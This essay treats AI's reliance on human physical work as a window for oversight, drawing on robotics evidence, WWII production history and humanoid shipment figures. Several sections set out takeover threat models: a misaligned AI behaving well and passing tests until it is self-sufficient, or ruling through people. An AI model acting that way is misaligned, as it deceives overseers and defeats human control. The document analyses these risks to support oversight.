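# Physical bottlenecks as a window for overseeing capable AI

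## Why capable AI still depends on people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on specialised chips in data centres and output text, code, images or control signals. The best of them outperform human experts at a growing share of desk work. To move anything in the physical world, though, a program needs either a person to do the job or an actuator, a device that turns a control signal into motion, such as the motor and gears in a robot's joint. In 2026, AI systems mostly depend on people for physical work. People dig the quartz that becomes silicon, run the factories that turn silicon into chips, keep power stations going and replace servers when they fail.

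The period of dependence is the time when AI is highly capable at cognitive work but still needs people for physical work. It matters to anyone worried about an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. As long as the systems cannot maintain their own chips and electricity supply, people can withhold that support. Any attempt to do without people would also require mines, factories and building sites, where somebody might notice it. On this view, the period of dependence is a window for oversight, when people can watch for trouble and still step in. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and how much protection it offers.

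### What a program cannot do alone

When a storm brings down a power line, a model can locate the break from sensor readings, order the parts and plan the repair. But a crew still has to drive out, clear the branches and join the cable, and each break is different. A model can also design a chip, but making it takes machines that etch the design into a silicon wafer, and people install, supply and repair those machines.

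Robots already do some physical work without people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence on fourteen robot tasks for the research group Epoch AI. Robots that mainly travel from place to place are in commercial use, such as the thousands of driverless haul trucks that Caterpillar and Komatsu have put to work at remote mines. Robots that have to handle objects mostly remain in the laboratory. The main exception is warehouse picking, where reliability exceeds 99% because the warehouse stays the same from day to day and its owner can arrange it around the machine. At the time of the review, no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, and the closest any had come to assembling furniture was a robot at Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a human drove all the screws.

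Part of the reason is that a robot can tolerate small errors when moving about but not when gripping. The larger obstacle is what Rivière and Denain call transfer: carrying a skill over to objects and places that were not in the training data. A robot that has learned to open one lock may be unable to open another. This limitation is tolerable in factories, up to a point, but not in power-line repair, construction or mine maintenance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that software agents improved from roughly 12% to 66.3% on a test of ordinary computer tasks, within six percentage points of people, while robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks.

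In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people. Cotra defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to operate this infrastructure and, as the larger task, repair and eventually replace all of it. To grow, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, they would need to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and add power sources. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for exhausted materials and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

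Whether an AI counts as self-sufficient depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient if people still run the station. The window therefore closes when companies install the robots, which may be some time after a model could first have used them. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period near the end, when robots are everywhere, a few people still do odd jobs, and nobody can be certain whether those people are replaceable.

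AI is some way from being able to do without people. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observed that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester, for example, needs a farmer. She thinks AI systems could soon advance AI research on their own, at least slowly, but producing chips and power without people would also require building enough actuators and putting AI in charge of them at enough sites. If she is right about that order, there will be a period when AI advances very fast but still relies on people for physical work.

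### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, they tried to find out why their forecasts differ.

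How long capable AI will depend on people depends largely on why humanoid robots, which have a roughly human form and could in principle use tools and workplaces built for people, are not very useful yet. Cotra leans towards weak software as the explanation. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so if the control software became good enough, there would already be robots to run it. She cites self-driving cars as a precedent, because the vehicles existed long before software that could drive them. Some of the 2026 evidence supports her. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, described robots that completed 778 folds across nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. The team behind them credited a stronger pretrained model, one that had learned from broad data before seeing the task. The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*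 cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The shortage seems to be of data, which could accumulate quickly once more robots are at work.

Lee thinks robot bodies are not good enough either. The human hand has many touch sensors, can apply exactly the force an object needs, and heals when cut. A robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge, and needs repair after a few days is a prototype, and he thinks it is still far from being as durable as a human worker.

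Reporting from China in 2026 mostly supports what he says about hands. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article on the short life of humanoid robots' parts, quoted a manager at a robot company who said that some bought-in hands broke after lifting a 5 kg load about fifty times. The hands cost under 10,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400), and their maker replied that the case was untypical and that its tests under load ran for up to a million cycles. An estimate from a research director at the warehouse-robot firm Geek+ is perhaps more telling. A warehouse robot grasps something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and hands from leading suppliers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months of work. Simple two-fingered grippers last well but cannot handle the range of goods. Hands are getting cheaper, which Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, attributed to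 competition among Chinese suppliers. But Wang also found that developers had yet to prove that such hands work reliably in industry at a competitive cost.

Software and hardware may not be separate problems here. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, and so lack the data to train on. If he is right, bad robot hands are one cause of bad software. The usual reply is that other sensors can compensate, as lidar does for cars that see less well than a human driver. Wear also limits the data, because a hand that lasts a month can collect only a month of it.

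Lee's other evidence is products that worked but spread slowly. Around 2020 he went to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots at George Mason University, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins slowed their spread. In June 2026 the company announced that it was leaving all of its more than sixty campuses and sending its 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). That could be a retreat or a move to a better market. Either way, 1,200 is a small number for a simple machine seven years after its launch at George Mason.

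The self-driving company Waymo supports Lee on how long it takes to get the software working and Cotra on how quickly deployment follows. Lee recalled that a decade ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Now that the software works, the fleet is growing quickly. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. In September the cars made about 1.53 million driverless trips in California, a record, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo is an imperfect guide to humanoids, though, because it could start from cars, which an existing industry already made cheaply and knew how to repair.

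Lee was asked whether one could simply extrapolate once good robots existed and output doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably with volume, but said that repair costs do not. He also doubts that companies will want humanoids for most jobs, since a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if a person carries the parts over. He thinks automation will take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and then stay there, with people doing the rest in every mine and along every cable route in the world. Even after a good prototype exists, he would allow ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion robots.

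Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by adding bigger knobs. This weakens his argument about hands and leaves durability and repair as the stronger half of his case. Cotra can also imagine a route that doesn't need robots, in which AI systems far beyond human ability direct laboratory research that ends in tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee does not rule that out, but finds it plausible that such a technology would take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence, but their disagreement matters a lot for oversight, because overseers could not track the laboratory route by counting robot factories.

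Lee and Cotra agree more about what to measure than about what the measurements will show. Both would track how many humanoid robots are produced and how good they are. Lee would also track their cost and ease of repair, and Cotra wants someone to map the entire AI production chain and record which steps still need people, and how many.

### The argument for a window

Suppose an AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of its makers, and it could better achieve its goals with people out of the way. In the darkest scenario in the literature, it kills everyone at once. The research group AI Impacts replied that, starting from a society like today's, an AI that did this would very probably destroy itself too. People run and repair the grid that supplies its electricity. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains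 in existence. Only a few firms operate at each step, and much of the necessary know-how is in their engineers' heads. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has reason to keep those people alive.

A capable AI could learn to do the work it depends on people for, but to be sure it could safely dispense with them, it would first have to run its own power supply and make its own chips, at least on a trial basis. The need for such trials might help oversight. It may be close to impossible to find out whether a very capable AI is lying about its aims, but it is much easier to find out whether it is making chips, because that takes buildings, machines and deliveries.

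Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation reached a similar requirement after his team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as means of human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he named four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to keep its actions hidden, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial catastrophe, and killing them would take further work after the economy had collapsed.

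The argument from dependence assumes an AI that cares about the future, but AI Impacts admits that murder-suicide happens among humans and could happen with AI. A reader commenting on the post complained that AI Impacts never considers dependence as a problem the AI would try to solve, and so overlooks partial solutions. For example, if chips last five years or more, an AI that had secured its electricity would have that long to learn to make new ones. It would need power and maintenance from the first day, but a plan that covered only those would be smaller and harder to spot than one that covered the whole supply chain.

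### Keeping the workers, or waiting them out

A bigger difficulty is that a takeover does not require killing anyone useful. The Existential Risk Observatory made this point against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom kill the population they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people by the Observatory's count. An AI that gained control in a similar way could keep people working for as long as it needed them, and would be in no hurry to kill them afterwards.

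Germany occupied the Netherlands even though it needed the Dutch to keep working, so depending on people does not rule out taking control of them. The Rotterdam case is a limited comparison for AI, though, because the bombers had crews and an army behind them. An AI that still depends on people has no such force unless people supply it or connect it to weapons. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* credits Cotra with the view that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable takeover, which is a stronger claim than she made. Cotra ties self-sufficiency to extinction, and thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and hold control firmly while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

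The defenders of the window answer that ruling through people is difficult. AI Impacts notes that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. How few people might be enough is a separate question. In the comments under an earlier article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee considered what an AI could do with a trillion dollars. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

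All this is persuasive if the AI sets out to build a private army. Lee's readers pointed to more ordinary ways of getting physical work done. Warehouse staff already pack and ship items assigned by computer, and anyone who earns money online can hire people remotely in other cities. Lee could not see how an AI could go from there to controlling the world, but admitted that something smarter than him might see a way.

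The second, more serious difficulty is that a misaligned AI that needs people has every reason to behave well until it no longer needs them. It would do its work, pass its tests and help to build the robots, so good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a system is misaligned at 20%, and that a well-aligned system never causes trouble. If a misaligned system would give itself away within a year 70% of the time, a year without trouble lowers the estimate to about 7%. If it is patient and would give itself away only 5% of the time, the same year lowers the estimate only to about 19%. The numbers are invented, but in general, a year without trouble is weaker evidence of safety the more likely a misaligned system is to stay quiet.

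One reply is that waiting is risky for the AI. Developers frequently retrain and replace their models, so a system that waits may be gone before it has a chance to act, and its successor may have different goals. Some misaligned systems would therefore act early, while people could still stop them. This argument is reasonable, but it gives no assurance about a system that expects its successors to share its goals.

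Another reply is to watch for physical preparations instead of watching the AI's behaviour. Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near term would be trying to become less dependent on people, and that people could look for signs of this. But a patient AI may not have to do anything suspicious, because companies will make the same preparations for commercial reasons. Cotra expects AI firms, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will hold them back by more than a couple of years. From the outside, a robot factory built for profit would look the same as one that served an AI's hidden plan.

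Overseers should therefore monitor which steps still need people and how quickly that is changing. This works whether or not the AI is hiding anything, because it doesn't require judging the AI's motives. It also means that overseers may have to stop a dangerous step that is profitable and legal.

### When dependence helps oversight

Dependence on people is useful to an overseer only under three conditions, and a physical step has to meet all of them.

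The step must take long enough for people to notice, agree and act. Two years spent building a factory is ample for a planning office but may be too short for an international treaty.

For a physical bottleneck to help with oversight, outsiders must be able to see it. If only the company doing the work knows about it, oversight depends on the company being candid, and on the AI being candid too if an AI system writes the company's reports. Permits, deliveries, power use and large workforces are hard to hide, but a small laboratory or a software change on existing robots is much easier.

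Someone must also have the authority and the practical means to stop it before the step is complete. Lee's local official who can refuse a permit qualifies, provided that the builder cannot simply go to the next county. Willingness matters too, because a government that has come to rely on what the machines produce may be able to halt them but unwilling to accept the losses.

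## War production: how fast factories have switched to new products

American factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, according to the Army Air Forces tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The government wanted the planes as soon as possible, and money was hardly a limit. Some of the work went to firms that normally made other things, such as cars. The American war economy is therefore a reasonable first test of how long a physical build-up takes when the need is urgent.

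### Willow Run

In January 1941, Ford Motor Company executives went to San Diego to see how Consolidated Aircraft built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber. Consolidated's goal was one bomber a day. Sherman and Shackman describe in *Willow Run's Glory Days* how Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, stayed up until four in the morning sketching a plant that would finish one an hour. He thought the plant would cost $200 million and need 100,000 workers.

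Ford broke ground at Willow Run, on farmland near Ypsilanti, Michigan, on 18 April 1941. The building went up quickly. Parts of the plant were operating by September, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, though Sherman and Shackman date the start of production to November. But the first bomber did not come off the line until about September 1942, and the plant produced very few for months afterward.

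| Period | Aircraft from Willow Run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 24 complete, or 56 with kits | *Aircraft and Equipment*; The Henry Ford |
| January 1943 | 31 or 37 | Sherman and Shackman; The Henry Ford |
| February 1943 | 70 | The Henry Ford |
| March 1943 | 96 | The Henry Ford |
| April 1943 | 146 | The Henry Ford |
| June 1943 | 190 | Sherman and Shackman |
| All of 1943 | 1,291 complete | *Aircraft and Equipment* |
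| March or April 1944 | 453 | Sherman and Shackman; The Henry Ford |
| All of 1944 | 3,991 complete | *Aircraft and Equipment* |

The kits were partly finished aircraft that Ford sent to Texas and Oklahoma for other companies to assemble. The 453 aircraft of spring 1944 took 468 working hours, close to Sorensen's one an hour. The plant worked two nine-hour shifts six days a week, so 468 hours was about a month.

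William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, whom Roosevelt brought in to organise war production, expected it to take 18 months to get the machine tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Willow Run roughly matched this forecast, taking about 17 months from groundbreaking to its first bomber and 18 or 19 more to reach one bomber an hour.

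Tooling caused much of the first delay. Consolidated worked without blueprints or accurate measuring tools and fitted the major components by hand, so no two of its planes were the same. Ford had to redesign parts of the aircraft before it could mass-produce them. One landing-gear pivot had nearly a hundred welds that each needed an X-ray, and Ford's engineers replaced it with three large castings. Nine hundred people worked night and day to design the tools, which eventually included more than 30,000 dies for stamping metal, about as many as eight or nine changes of car model would have needed.

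The production target and the aircraft's design also kept changing. According to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*, the first plan was for 100 kits a month, but in the spring of 1941 it grew to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers, which meant more than doubling the size of the plant. Once the line was running, the government repeatedly asked for design changes. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so every change required expensive retooling.

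*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, describes how the air force eventually worked around this problem. Factories kept building a standard model, and separate modification centres then added the guns, armour or fuel tanks that each theatre of war needed. The production figures therefore include some aircraft that were not yet ready to fight. The first centre opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

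Willow Run also had trouble housing, training and keeping workers. The plant was 35 miles from Detroit, with no highway or streetcar connection, and by early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles. Some landlords let the same room to two people on different shifts. Government dormitories for 3,000 opened only in early 1943. Recruits needed training, and many soon left. Across the industry in 1942, aircraft makers had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, visited twice.

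*The Production Record* notes that Ford was slower to start production than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. Still, a car company learning to make bombers is probably the better comparison for a sudden switch to making robots, because few of the firms switching would have made robots before.

Nearly two years passed between groundbreaking and the first month in which the plant produced more than a few dozen aircraft. Monthly output then rose about sixfold between January and June 1943, doubling roughly every two months. An overseer who watched the building site and the orders for dies would have had plenty of time to decide what to do about the plant, but very little if they had waited for the bombers to appear.

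### From one plant to a growth rate

Willow Run's output rose 54-fold in 1943 and threefold in 1944, because a new plant starts from nothing. Averaging over many plants gives a better estimate of how fast a whole industry can grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, does this by comparing output growth before and after demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in demand that make money no longer the limit on production.

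They express growth as a yearly multiplier. If output multiplies by m every year, then after t years it is m^t times what it was. Output has doubled when m^t = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

t = ln 2 / ln m years

For American fighter planes after the shock, m was 2.8, so the doubling time was 0.693 / 1.030 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. The first two columns of figures below are Epoch's, and the other two are calculated from them.

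| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after | Speed-up (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |
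| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, a shock made output's yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. For example, if a product's output was growing by 25% a year, its multiplier would rise from 1.25 to between 1.75 and 2.75, and its output would double every 8 to 15 months instead of about every three years. In the wartime cases, growth of this kind lasted for years, then output fell sharply as soon as the demand went away.

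Fighters, tanks and shells fit the range, but rubber and drones do not. The United States made almost no synthetic rubber before the war, so even modest output would be a large multiple of where it started. Building the industry took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The drone multiplier of 1.32 is harder to interpret. According to Denain and Rivière, makers of FPV drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, started in small workshops without ordinary factories and reached more than two million a year. The multiplier is hard to reconcile with that growth, and may reflect a broader count of drones. If the workshops are more representative, some products can spread without the long and conspicuous wait for a factory that Willow Run involved.

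Epoch's fighter figure may be a little high. The official tables show 1,689 fighters in 1940 and 24,005 in 1943, which means production grew about 2.4 times a year and doubled in just over nine months. Even in 1941, the fastest year, it grew only 2.6 times. Epoch may have counted from a different year. A difference of a month or so in doubling time matters little here, but the range comes from a handful of cases and depends on the starting year used for each.

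Denain and Rivière use the range to forecast robot production up to 2030, but are unsure whether it is too fast or too slow for robots. A robot that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of these products did. But a wartime government could order whole industries to change what they made, which no robot company can do.

### Counting German tanks

For the first years of the war, Allied estimates of German tank production were very wrong. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that informants and prisoners produced so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any figure. Most analysts chose a number that seemed reasonable to them, and the German victories in Poland and France made very large numbers plausible.

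In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London tried something else. German tanks, tyres and engines carried serial numbers, and the Allies had captured a good many of them. Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that every tank is equally likely to fall into Allied hands. With k captured tanks, the highest of whose numbers is M, the best simple estimate of the total N is

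N = M + M/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) writes the same formula as M(1 + 1/k) − 1, where M is the highest number seen and k is how many tanks were captured. The total probably exceeds the highest number seen by about the average gap between the numbers. If the Allies have captured tanks 14, 37, 52 and 80, the 76 unseen numbers below 80 are spread over four gaps, an average of 19 per gap. Adding 19 to 80 gives 99, which matches the formula's result of 80 + 80/4 − 1 = 99.

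The real numbering was messier, because each manufacturer had its own bands of chassis numbers and often left the end of a block of 100 unused when the design changed. The analysts noticed that the chassis numbers of captured tanks had too many low final digits, and corrected for it. They then checked the result against engine numbers. Gearbox numbers were even more useful because they ran without a break, so one or two new tanks were enough to update an estimate.

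Ruggles and Brodie later compared the monthly estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Allied intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high. Methods that didn't use the markings also overestimated German tyre output, putting it at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month. The estimate from the markings was 175,500, and the true figure was about 186,100.

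Sometimes the analysts had very little to work from. Shortly before D-Day, Allied commanders heard rumours of large numbers of Panthers, a newer German tank, but had only two to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. For one tyre maker, the highest of about twenty mould numbers was 77, and the analysts concluded that it had about 80 moulds (the formula gives 79.85). British tyre makers could tell them how many tyres a mould produced. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944. The actual number was 276.

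The method worked because German manufacturers needed the serial numbers themselves, to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. Their attempts at secrecy were half-hearted. When codes replaced company names, for example, Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them instead. A manufacturer that knew about the method could number its products at random, but this would make its own repair depots' work harder.

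Estimating production from markings also failed in ways that matter for oversight. Estimates of assault gun production were 71% too low in 1942 because field teams had neglected to record the guns' markings. For the V-1 flying bomb, analysts had to rely on the numbers on components. They estimated that 18,000 bombs were produced in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up assembly, and the real figure was probably no more than 6,000.

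The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, but the actual figure was 1,900. Germany had used up many early rockets in tests. These had a separate series of serial numbers, and none landed in England, where they could have been inspected. Outsiders would have the same problem counting robots that a company kept inside its own factories. For robots on general sale, counting should be easier than it was in 1943, because an overseer could buy a few.

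The Allies knew the number of tanks but had no authority over the factories. They used the tyre figures to judge whether the industry was worth bombing. An overseer in peacetime would want a milder means of control, such as the American government had over factories at home.

### Steering industry with three metals

When the United States began to rearm, officials gave each contract a priority rating, and factories had to fill the highest-rated orders first. No official wanted to be responsible for delaying a tank, so they gave nearly every contract the top rating. The government added higher ratings, but the same thing happened, and by the spring of 1942 the system was not working.

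In November 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed a few metals that most weapons contained, instead of trying to rule on every product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) listed these metals as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, in specified shapes and forms, and left room to add others. Aluminium was especially easy to control because in 1940 a single company made all of it in the United States. That made it a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that they, or their government, can hold up production of everything that needs it.

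*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains how the plan worked. The army, the navy and other "claimant agencies" told the Board how much of each metal they would need. There were fourteen of these agencies by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The Board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency had to cut its programmes to fit, then divided its allotment among its main contractors, along with allotment numbers that served as ration tickets. Contractors passed the numbers down to their subcontractors, and so on until an order reached a mill, which filled it and reported the shipment to the Board. Cheating was a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

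In the last quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. The Board expected the mills to make about 15.4 million. It allotted 16.7 million, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure, but this was still 15% less than the agencies had requested.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the plan came too late to cause the great rise in American war production, which historians used to credit to it. It started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They compare the build-up to a gold rush, in which firms and workers hurried towards high profits and wages without anyone directing them. *The Production Record* does credit the plan with a smoother supply of aluminium after the summer of 1943, but it also mentions better ways of working the metal. Landon-Lane and Rockoff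 point out that metal was no longer very short by then, and that contractors did not use all their tickets.

An overseer would want to know whether a system like this could slow production down, rather than whether the plan sped it up. In principle it could, since a contractor without an allotment number would struggle to get steel from a mill. In practice the Board had some trouble. The office that allocated aluminium for aircraft overstated its needs and avoided making the cuts the plan required for two quarters, even though it was part of the same government.

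The timing is more worrying. The Board existed from January 1942, but it didn't have a compulsory system that worked until eighteen months later, after one failed scheme and a long search for qualified staff. By then the boom it was supposed to control was nearly over. A government that wanted to ration the inputs to a robot boom would need the rules and staff ready before the boom began.

Production of B-24 bombers at Ford's Willow Run plant stopped because the government's orders ended. In September 1944 Ford was planning to raise output to 650 a month when the government, which now wanted the larger B-29, cut its order. The line closed the following June. The government could end production this way because it was the only customer. A company selling robots to thousands of businesses could keep producing after losing any one of them.

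### A build-up that everyone could see and most people wanted

The government paid for Willow Run, and Truman complained that the plant was too slow. The war years are therefore good evidence of how fast industry can grow with a government's help, but poor evidence of how fast a government would act against growth that it found profitable or reassuring. Its officials would first have to agree that there was a problem, and in 1942 officials in Washington took months to agree on how to share out steel.

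It would also have been hard to hide a plant with 42,331 workers. Buses brought them from Detroit in 165 trips a day, the authorities built an expressway for them, and by the end of 1943 about 15,000 people were living in temporary housing next to the plant. Employment in the aircraft industry rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. These people could talk about the work or refuse to do it. When strikes threatened important plants, the air force helped to settle them, and occasionally had to take over a plant and run it. A factory staffed mostly by robots would have far fewer people who could reveal its existence or stop production.

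Capable AI might also shorten some of the delays. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, one of the main limits on aircraft production was how fast management could grow. The five leading airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later, and there were not enough experienced managers and engineers. AI systems could presumably do much of the managers' planning and help design tools from the first day, but they would still have to wait for people or machines to cut the dies and pour the concrete. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers are in charge throughout, so their growth rates could be too slow for a build-up that AI directs.

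## Humanoid robot factories in 2025 and 2026

Any growth in humanoid robot production at wartime rates would start from a small base. Factories worldwide made between 13,000 and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They shipped about as many in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Tesla has started production on a California line designed to make a million a year. But Tesla expects to need at least another year to bring that line up to speed, and most humanoids sold so far are used for shows, data collection or research.

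### Counting the robots

The lower figure for 2025 comes from the research firm Omdia and appears in Ngo (2026), *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. The higher one comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and Denain and Rivière reached about the same number for Epoch AI. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids, about 80% of the world total, which implies an even higher total of about 18,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) repeats Xinhua's count.

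Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 vary more. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, to more than 22,000. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

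The largest total, 36,000, comes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan and appears in EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). It includes small robots, robots on wheels and robots that only run fixed programs. Only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with AI. The count for the same six months could therefore be anywhere from 6,000 to 36,000, depending on the definition of a humanoid. Anyone writing a rule based on the number of humanoids would first have to define the term.

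Counterpoint put global humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at over 16,000, which brought its nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). In August the firm had forecast a little over 50,000 for the whole year. That forecast now looks cautious, since shipments would reach it even if they fell 25% in the fourth quarter.

Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so the rise to 16,000 corresponds to a doubling time of roughly eight months. American fighter production grew at about that rate during the war. Denain and Rivière measured a six-month doubling time for humanoids from 2022 to 2025. They don't rely much on that figure, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers wanted the robots for research or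 publicity. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more. Factories made about 81,000 of those in 2025, largely for inspection and security work, and output was doubling every ten months.

### Who makes them

Two Chinese companies make about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. By Counterpoint Research's count, Shanghai-based AgiBot shipped around 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree shipped more than 7,000. Galbot and UBTECH shipped about a thousand each, and Leju Robotics shipped 650. Smart Analytics Global reports lower numbers for the leaders, but Counterpoint notes that it ranks the same five companies in the same order. China has more than 140 humanoid makers in all, many of them small.

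China's share is less clear. Barclays estimated it at about 85% for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global put Chinese manufacturers' share at more than 97%. Koetsier cited 95% from IDC's data, but TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reported a much lower figure from the same firm. The higher figure may cover robots from Chinese companies, and the lower one robots delivered in China.

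On any of these figures, the Chinese government is the only one that could do much to slow humanoid production today. An order to just two of the 140 companies, AgiBot and Unitree, would cover most of the output. If the higher shares are right, closing every robot factory in the United States would cut world output by only a few per cent. The power to stop production, one of the three conditions for useful oversight, therefore exists, but the government that holds it wants the industry to grow and is paying for it to do so. Fortune describes massive state support and a place for humanoids in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

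Outsiders can see some of what these companies do. Unitree and UBTECH have to publish accounts because they are listed on stock exchanges. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September 2026, which fits reasonably well with the research firms' estimates of its shipments.

### What the robots do all day

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. About 19% greeted or guided customers, or served them in places such as unstaffed pharmacies. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, so roughly 4,000 robots went into work that an industrial economy depends on.

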